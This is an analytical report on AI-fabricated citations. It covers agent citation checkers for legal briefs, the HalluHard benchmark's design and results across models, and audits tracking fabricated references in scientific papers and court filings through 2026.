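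Liu and colleagues gave AI agents up to 30 steps per text to search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The table shows what share of each kind of error two of the agents found. Claude Code is Anthropic's own agent software, so the table compares whole systems, not just models.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
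| Case name and citation do not match | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Court's decision misrepresented | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |
| All errors | 84% | 63% |
| Flagged passages that were really wrong | 41% | 76% |

Agents can already find almost all invented cases. But most of the GPT-5 agent's flags were false, and that share would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, where errors are less common than in the test. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Running out of steps caused more than a third of the GPT-5 agent's misses, so a higher step limit might help. Checking full briefs would take much more work than checking these excerpts, since the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations.

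Restricted access to court opinions limits any checker, however capable its model. US opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. CourtListener could not find about 10% of the citations in the original briefs. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it looked for other evidence, such as a later opinion that cited the same case.

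Free copies of opinions also often lack the official page numbers. Liu and colleagues blame this for the poor results on page citations, but it can't be the only cause, because GPT-5 found 53% of the page-citation errors and Claude Code found 4% with access to the same free database. Access is better in Canada, where the free database CanLII covers all the country's courts and one tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search". However, CanLII does not allow automated agents to use it.

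Citation checkers will still be needed if models keep inventing cases. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and the commercial database Westlaw, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell from around 25% of citations for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, concludes that free and low-cost models are "likely not improving" in legal use.

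The data support this only up to late 2025, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.1 several times. GPT-5.1 was still far more accurate than GPT-3.5, so the evidence shows a setback after a large improvement. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a checker has more to verify even when the rate stays the same. This burden is heaviest for people who represent themselves in court, because they often rely on free chatbots and can't afford the databases needed to check the answers.

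## Whether a real source supports the claim attached to it

A database can show that an article or court case exists, but someone has to read it to tell whether it supports the claim attached to it. The second check is also harder for software. In Liu and colleagues' test of legal citations, both AI agents caught more of the invented cases than of the misrepresented decisions.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models' citations support their claims. In one of its examples, a model writes that SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper exists and the reference is correct, so the citation would pass a lookup, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time.

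Checking such claims by hand is slow. Two postgraduate students working with Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims, because they had to understand the cited papers first. In 7.5% of cases, they still disagreed about whether the source supported the claim.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding.

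- Law: most questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and a language model wrote another 50 based on past California bar exams. One asks whether a court can admit testimony about a defendant's travel plans.
- Research: GPT-5-mini wrote questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers have over 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30.
- Medicine: GPT-5-mini wrote exam-style questions from published treatment guidelines.
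- Coding: the questions concern four programming languages, Python, Scala, R and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that perform a particular networking task.

After the first answer, another language model generates two follow-up user questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

In law, research and medicine, an automated judge then checks the citations:

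1. A language model picks out claims that come with a reference.
2. The judge searches the web for each claim, up to five times, until it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the most promising web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the reference is correct and, separately, whether the source supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

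A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. The hallucination rate is the share of such claims among those the judge could verify. A true statement with the wrong source therefore counts as a hallucination, and a false statement without a citation doesn't count. The rate measures how reliable the citations are rather than how often the model is wrong.

Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge instead checks it for nonexistent packages, broken imports, and calls to nonexistent functions or options. A response with any of these errors counts as hallucinated. HalluHard's overall score averages the four subjects, so it combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

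To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three subjects with citations and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. In coding, they used all 200 questions, which gave 600 responses.

The judge agreed with the two students' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of decisions about support. SAFE, an older checker that sees only the short excerpts in search results, agreed with the students on 81.8% of the support decisions. An excerpt can omit the passage that supports a claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to support a false one. The new judge's lead is plausible but small, since six percentage points on this sample is about seven claims.

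A judge that disagrees with people on 12% of claims can misstate a model's hallucination rate. If all its mistakes went in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate of about 18% or 42%. The 1,500-word limit may cause some mistakes, because the supporting sentence may be in a part of the paper that the judge did not select. Comparisons between models are safer because the same judge checked them all. The agreement figures come from ten answers to research questions, so the judge may be more or less reliable in law and medicine.

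### What web search fixes

Web search lowered the average hallucination rate for both models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without it.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
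| Medicine (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding (responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Most of the improvement came from research and medicine, where citations from memory were very poor. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Opus 4.5's rate in coding were slightly higher with search, but these differences are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2 had a lower average than Opus 4.5 without search and a higher one with it, so a model's ability to cite from memory is a poor guide to how well it uses search results.

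These conclusions rest on only two models. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned. They also tested the open-weight models only without search, because the developers' APIs did not include it.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source did not support the claim. Search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support from the cited source. Some claims fail both checks, so the next table counts each claim once. The middle two rows are calculated from the reported rates.

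| Research questions, share of claims | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference wrong or nonexistent | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Reference correct, claim unsupported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Reference correct, claim supported | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |
| Any hallucination | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |

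For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the incorrect references but barely changed the share of claims whose reference was correct yet did not support them. A perfect checker that tested only whether references were correct would have removed the remaining 6.4%, but about half of the citations that passed would still not have supported their claims. SciWeave, the research assistant that cites only papers it has retrieved, had a similar problem.

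Opus 4.5 improved in both respects with search. When its references were correct, the source supported the claim about 26% of the time without search and 76% with it. For GPT-5.2, the figure rose from 34% to 51%. Because the two models differed so much on the same questions with the same judge, unsupported citations are not an unavoidable result of using search.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the kinds of sources the models used. Claude cited far more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and a few lines of its abstract may guess details of its methods or results. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read, rather than from reading them more carefully. Choosing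 such sources makes its citations more accurate, but an encyclopedia page is less useful to someone who needs the original study.

Training data may explain why the models, without search, are more accurate about papers' titles than their contents. Many web pages and bibliographies repeat a well-known paper's title, while a detail from its fourth table may appear only in the paper itself. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues about facts that rarely appear in training text. In coding, the models similarly called nonexistent functions or used nonexistent options more often than they imported or installed nonexistent packages, and package names are much more common online than details of how each function behaves.

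### Thinking helps most on legal questions

Fan and colleagues also ran the legal questions at several levels of reasoning effort, without search.

| Legal questions | Reasoning effort | Hallucinated claims | Different works cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
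| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Turning reasoning on cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported claims by more than a quarter at every effort level. The rate rose from low to medium effort, but that may be chance, because the claims come from only 100 conversations and claims in the same conversation often share a source. Opus 4.5's rate barely changed between effort levels. Fan and colleagues did not report its rate with reasoning off, so turning reasoning on may have helped it as much as it helped GPT-5.2. Tests of factual recall also suggest that most of the benefit comes from turning reasoning on and little from extending it.

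Thinking helped less in other subjects than in law, where the gain was about 13 percentage points. At the default effort, it lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 79.4% to 75.3% in research and from 36.8% to 32.2% in coding, while the rate in medicine rose slightly, from 72.7% to 74.0%. This may be because many legal questions ask the model to apply a well-known rule to a set of facts. A model can reason through such a problem, but it can't work out what a medical guideline recommends if it never learned the guideline.

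DeepSeek-V3.2 did not benefit from thinking. Its average hallucination rate was 75.8% in standard mode and 76.8% in thinking mode, and in coding the rate rose from 67.8% to 74.6% with thinking. Since the two modes belong to the same model family and faced the same questions, the result is evidence against a general rule that thinking either reduces or increases hallucination.

Answer length complicates these comparisons. At higher effort, both models cited more works and gave longer, more detailed answers. Suppose GPT-5.2 makes ten cited claims without thinking and 18 at high effort. At the rates in the table, both answers would average between four and five hallucinated claims, even though each claim at high effort is much more reliable. Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims per answer, so their results cannot show whether the number of hallucinated claims per answer rose or fell.

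### Why later answers are worse

In the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. Each time a model answers, it receives the whole conversation, including any false references it has already given. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later.

Repetition can explain only part of the rise, because most incorrect references did not reappear. A mistake can also carry over without the reference, for example if the model invents a court ruling in its first answer and explains the ruling's consequences in its second. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because a user who has read a general answer tends to ask about details, and models are less reliable on details. Asking the same follow-up questions in a new conversation, or after a corrected first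 answer, would help separate these explanations.

In coding, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation. These conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling a special case, which gave the model fewer chances to invent packages. The type of follow-up request can therefore matter more than any tendency to repeat earlier mistakes.

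### Rare facts and invented ones

High rates could mean that models invent answers freely, or that they have some information about the subject but too little to be precise. Fan and colleagues investigated this with 350 short questions. For art and for research, they asked about both invented items and real but little-known ones, such as paintings by minor artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. They used the same question templates for both.

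The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title does not appear in the training text, so the model has little to build on. An obscure real paper may be mentioned there a few times, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it right. The models also declined far more often in this short-answer test than in the long conversations, where they could leave out a detail or surround a doubtful one with more reliable ones.

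The finding doesn't mean that current models reliably recognize things that don't exist. Several of the models Jung and Gonen tested, most of them older or smaller, often treated made-up terms as real. But it helps explain why unsupported citations are so common, since models often cite real papers on the right subject that they have learned little about.

GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often with thinking on, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek tended to decline less often. Earlier, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less than the standard models they came from. The newer results suggest that the effect of thinking on abstention depends on how developers train a model to use it.

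### Do the results describe ordinary use?

HalluHard's questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so GPT-5.2's 38.2% on it is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues chose subjects in which little-known information is common and mistakes have serious consequences, because models had nearly mastered earlier tests. On SimpleQA, one of those tests, GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of questions correctly, and about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong.

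Obscure questions account for only part of the difficulty. Half the research questions come from papers with over 1,000 citations, and one asks how survival analysis, a standard method in medical statistics, deals with patients whose outcome is unknown. Any textbook on the subject covers this. A model may well explain it correctly and still fail, because it must also name a source for each claim and describe correctly what the source contains. OpenAI's rate of below 1% for GPT-5.2 on legal prompts measured factual errors in answers to ordinary requests, which did not require a source for each claim. Both results can be right, but HalluHard's is more relevant to students, lawyers and researchers who intend to use the citations.

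People also disagree about how useful tests without search are. Some argue that few ChatGPT users face the conditions that produced the rates of 53.8% and 60.0% from memory, because hardly anyone who needs sources should be turning search off. But many developers use models without web access, and Shi and colleagues found that leading models used as citation checkers didn't always search when they could.

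This disagreement matters less for unsupported citations, because about 30% of Opus 4.5's claims and about half of GPT-5.2's claims on research questions still lacked support with search on. A more relevant objection is that Fan and colleagues used the default search tools in the developers' APIs. A better harness could open the PDFs and compare each claim with its source before answering. Fan and colleagues expect such improvements to help. They consider detailed claims with citations more tractable than rare facts, because new rare facts keep appearing.

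The percentages are also out of date, since both companies have replaced these models several times. HalluHard's comparisons suggest that newer and larger models do better. Without search, the average rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking. That is a drop of about a sixth, while OpenAI's own test without browsing reportedly showed a drop of about a third between the same two models. OpenAI did not design HalluHard. Larger models of the same generation also had lower rates, with 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. If these trends continued, current models should do better than those in the tables. It is uncertain how much better their citations are, because search had such different effects on the support for GPT-5.2's and Opus 4.5's claims.

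### Commercial legal research tools

Most of HalluHard's legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which tested research tools that the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. These tools retrieve cases and other documents from the publishers' own databases and then use a language model to write an answer. Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it described the law incorrectly or cited a source that did not support what it said.

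The legal research tools did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Retrieving documents from a reliable legal database therefore did not ensure that the answer described them correctly. A tool can provide a working link to a real case and still miss that a later ruling overturned it, or mistake one side's argument for the court's decision.

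The tests took place in 2024, so the results describe early versions of these products, but the range is still cited as if it were current. *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (Voss, September 2026) states that legal AI tools are "still" hallucinating 17% to 33% of the time.

These rates are close to HalluHard's 33.0% and 35.6% for the two models with search on legal questions, but the older study counted responses, while HalluHard counts claims. If each claim had a 33% chance of failing, independently of the others, a response with five claims would contain at least one failure about 86% of the time. HalluHard also requires a citation for each claim and checks it against the source, so the comparison doesn't show that the 2024 tools were better than the newer models. A lawyer comparing products needs to know whether an advertised error rate refers to claims or to whole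 answers.

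## Whether fabricated citations are declining in papers and court filings

Tests like HalluHard measure what a model writes in response to researchers' questions. The citations in a published paper or court filing also depend on which model the author used and whether anyone checked them. Fabricated references in scientific papers were still becoming more common when the latest large audits ended, in August 2025 and February 2026. Court decisions about fabricated citations in filings multiplied during 2025 but have apparently declined since early 2026.

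### Non-existent references in preprints and journals

The largest audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, from May 2026. Yian Yin (not the Yin of *The Reasoning Trap*) and five co-authors checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, mainly in biomedicine. The researchers looked only for titles that do not exist, in four steps:

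1. A program looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. The language model GPT-4o-mini removed references that were probably not academic, such as news stories, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles more carefully and looked them up again. This left 1.54%.
4. They searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted any title with a clear match or with consistent citations in several papers.

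Some of the remaining references are real works that the databases lack or the program misread. Such failures also occurred before chatbots, at a fairly stable rate until late 2022, so Yin's team treats the earlier rate as a baseline and counts only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% had none later, the estimate would be 0.4%. The method can't identify which references are fake, but it keeps ordinary errors from inflating the total.

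| August 2025 | Hallucinated, as a share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Nearly two thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, so peer-reviewed journals contain many of these references too. The team estimates 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued after August.

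The unmatched rate started to climb in 2023, but the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Yin's team suggests that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that generate citations from web content. That would count against the case for harnesses, since these products are supposed to find real sources. But the team did not test this explanation, and a gradual increase in researchers asking chatbots for references could also explain the timing.

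The estimate assumes that the baseline would have stayed the same without language models. If authors now cite more recent work that the databases don't yet cover, some of the excess references are real. AI use is probably still a major cause, because arXiv papers with more signs of AI-written text also have more non-existent references, with a moderate correlation of 0.44 across subfields.

Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It doesn't count a citation as fabricated if the title is real but the authors are invented, or if the title is invented but several papers have already cited it. The team found a growing number of these invented titles in Google Scholar.

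Rates of fabricated citations are highest in the social sciences and computer science, where AI-assisted writing is especially common. They are also higher for single authors and small teams. Before 2023, last authors on affected papers had published 62% less on arXiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central than last authors on similar papers from the same field and period. About half of those on SSRN had published nothing. By 2025, last authors on affected papers were publishing many more papers than before and had largely caught up with the comparison group.

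Most affected papers contain only a few such references. The share of arXiv papers in which some, but no more than 10%, of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern fits many authors accepting a few of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them better than it fits a few authors generating whole bibliographies.

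### The audit of biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second audit, which runs into early 2026, as a letter in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch reports the results in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | As a percentage (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
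| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.04% |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.22% |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 0.36% |

The share of affected papers therefore rose about tenfold. Retraction Watch also mentions a 12-fold increase in two years, which must be based on a different measure or different periods.

Topaz and colleagues scanned 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central and kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the PubMed database, according to the text of the letter in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that a program then compared each reference with the record for its identifier, filtered out likely false alarms, and searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The program classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work,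 and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else.

The program's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it called fabricated were not. If those false alarms occurred at a constant rate, they would make up a larger share of the low 2023 figure than of the 2026 figure, and the true increase would be more than tenfold.

The audit found far fewer fabrications than Yin's team did in the same archive. ThePrint reports that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references checked were fabricated, and that they appeared in 2,810 papers. That is about 1.4 per affected paper, and the scanned papers averaged 39 checked references each. At the early 2026 rate, about 0.013% of references would be fabricated, compared with the 0.27% that Yin's team estimated for August 2025.

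This twentyfold gap probably exists mainly because the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit would usually catch it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of their flags were right but not how many fabrications they missed. The one-in-277 figure is therefore better evidence that fabricated references are increasing than of how common they are. The audit also could not determine what caused the fabrications. The researchers mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research.

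### Accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025

The best-known conference case is NeurIPS 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that GPTZero scanned all 4,841 accepted papers. Its staff then confirmed 100 hallucinated citations by hand. These came from 53 papers, or 1.1% of the total. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers, according to Fortune (2026). Neralla and colleagues tested their checker on the same 100 citations.

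*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives a much higher figure. It estimates that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers, or about 240, has at least two likely hallucinated references. Its definition includes real works with substantially wrong author lists but excludes errors in the year or venue. The references it counts are "likely" hallucinated, while GPTZero's staff confirmed each of theirs. Comparing GPTZero's 53 papers for 2025 with the newer checker's count for the next conference could therefore show a fourfold increase even if the rate of hallucinated references had not changed. *Phantom References* avoids this problem by applying one checker to several years, and it finds increases at several conferences after ChatGPT's release.

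### Court decisions about hallucinated material

Courts began dealing with fabricated citations soon after ChatGPT appeared. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has collected court decisions involving AI-hallucinated material. He includes a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, as well as some cases in which AI use was only alleged. The database counts decisions, not citations or sanctions. Some entries involve only false quotations or misrepresented rulings from real cases.

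| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The first two totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from the legal data company Vaquill, and the last from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

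The total number of cases can only grow, but new ones were added more slowly during 2026. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin was finding five or six cases a day in December 2025, or around 500 a quarter. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

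Part of the decline may disappear as late entries arrive. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had 690 in mid-December 2025, and two more weeks at five or six a day would have added about 90. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, as these totals suggest, Charlotin added about 160 of the older cases after the end of 2025. A similar increase from late additions, about a fifth, would raise the third quarter of 2026 to around 450, almost as high as the first. Decisions also come after the filings they concern, sometimes by months, so they reflect the models people used earlier.

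Vaquill downloaded Charlotin's database on October 12, 2026 and counted 1,492 US cases, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to that date. The database's coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate UK tracker, which also includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October.

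*A Typology of Typos* examined millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and detected no spike in invalid citations, according to the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots. The researchers say that people are bad at citations too, and that distinguishing AI errors from human errors is very hard at this scale.

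This result is compatible with the growth in Charlotin's database. If filings contained 10 million citations and 600,000 were defective, another 5,000 invented by AI would raise the defective share from 6.00% to 6.05%, which is too little to notice. Yin's team could detect increases of a few tenths of a percentage point because its baseline was much lower. But the legal study makes it unlikely that AI had added several percentage points to the share of bad citations by 2025.

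### Why counts can rise while models improve

The number of fabricated citations in released documents is the product of three factors:

fabricated citations released = AI-assisted documents × fabricated citations per document × share that nobody catches

Suppose AI use grows tenfold, better models halve the number of fabricated citations per document, and authors check no more carefully than before.

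| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted documents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fabricated citations per document | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Share that nobody catches | 50% | 50% |
| Fabricated citations released | 200 | 1,000 |

The count rises fivefold even though each document is twice as reliable. Dividing by the total number of papers does not correct for this, because the total includes papers written without AI. If 100,000 papers appear in both periods, the rate also rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1 per 100 papers. The increase in the biomedical audit is therefore compatible with the falling error rates in developers' system cards.

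Improvements in AI tools can cause some of the growth in their use. Liu and colleagues cite an argument that cheaper legal drafting will lead to more filings, so checking citations can take more work even if each filing contains fewer errors.

Counts like Charlotin's also depend on the share of released fabrications that someone later notices and records. Suppose courts record 10% of 1,000 fabricated citations one year and 25% of 800 the next. The recorded number doubles from 100 to 200, although the true number has fallen by a fifth. Better checking lowers the count if it happens before release and raises it if it happens afterward.

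eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in 2025, because it should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a reasonable point about Charlotin's own searches. But if no judge noticed a fake citation in 2023, there is no decision for anyone to find now. Judges who have read about *Mata v. Avianca* are also more likely to look up a suspicious case. Detection explains less of the increase in the two scientific audits, since each applied the same method to every year.

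### Which factors researchers have measured

Researchers have measured AI use only indirectly, and no one knows how many court filings involve it. Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The survey measures the share of people who use AI, but a person may now use it for many more filings than before. Yin's team estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts, which shows help with writing but not whether a chatbot supplied the references.

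The number of fabricated citations per document, which is easier to measure in tests, is the number of citations times the share that are fabricated. In the tests that Liu and colleagues ran on free ChatGPT's default models, the share fell overall while the number of citations per document grew. If a newer model halves the share but cites twice as many cases, a filing contains as many fabrications as before.

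Researchers can learn little about actual filings from such tests unless they know which models people used. Authors may use an old or free model, or one without search, long after better ones come out. Fabrication rates vary widely between models. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, had 33 models cite sections of statutes from memory. Gemini 4 Carbon invented 3 of 3,995 citations, or 0.08%, while GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. If Carbon wrote nine out of ten citations and GLM 5.3 Flash wrote the rest, about 95% of the fabrications would still come from GLM 5.3 Flash, so improvements in the best models would hardly affect the total.

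Most court records don't identify the model. Of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found a named tool in 117. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. People who represent themselves are more likely than lawyers to depend on free chatbots, but nobody has measured how many do.

No one has measured how many fabricated citations authors remove before they submit a document. Yin's team estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check bibliographies. The team also found that 85.3% of the non-existent references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained when the preprints were published in journals. Corrections are even rarer after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. Conferences such as ICLR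 now screen references automatically, which should lower the share of fabricated references that gets through, but these figures mostly predate such screening.

With so many unknowns, a falling count is more informative than a rising one. If lawyers and the public use AI more than they did in early 2026, and the number of court decisions about fake citations is still down once late entries are added, then other factors must have lowered the count by more than the growth in use raised it. One possibility is Charlotin's explanation that models and tools have improved. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully because courts have punished others, or judges may no longer write about every fake citation they find.

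The scientific audits can't yet show whether a similar decline has begun. Papers published in early 2026 often took months to write and review, so many of their references probably came from models released in 2025 or earlier. To detect the effect of newer models, researchers would have to repeat the audits with the same methods on papers from late 2026 and 2027.
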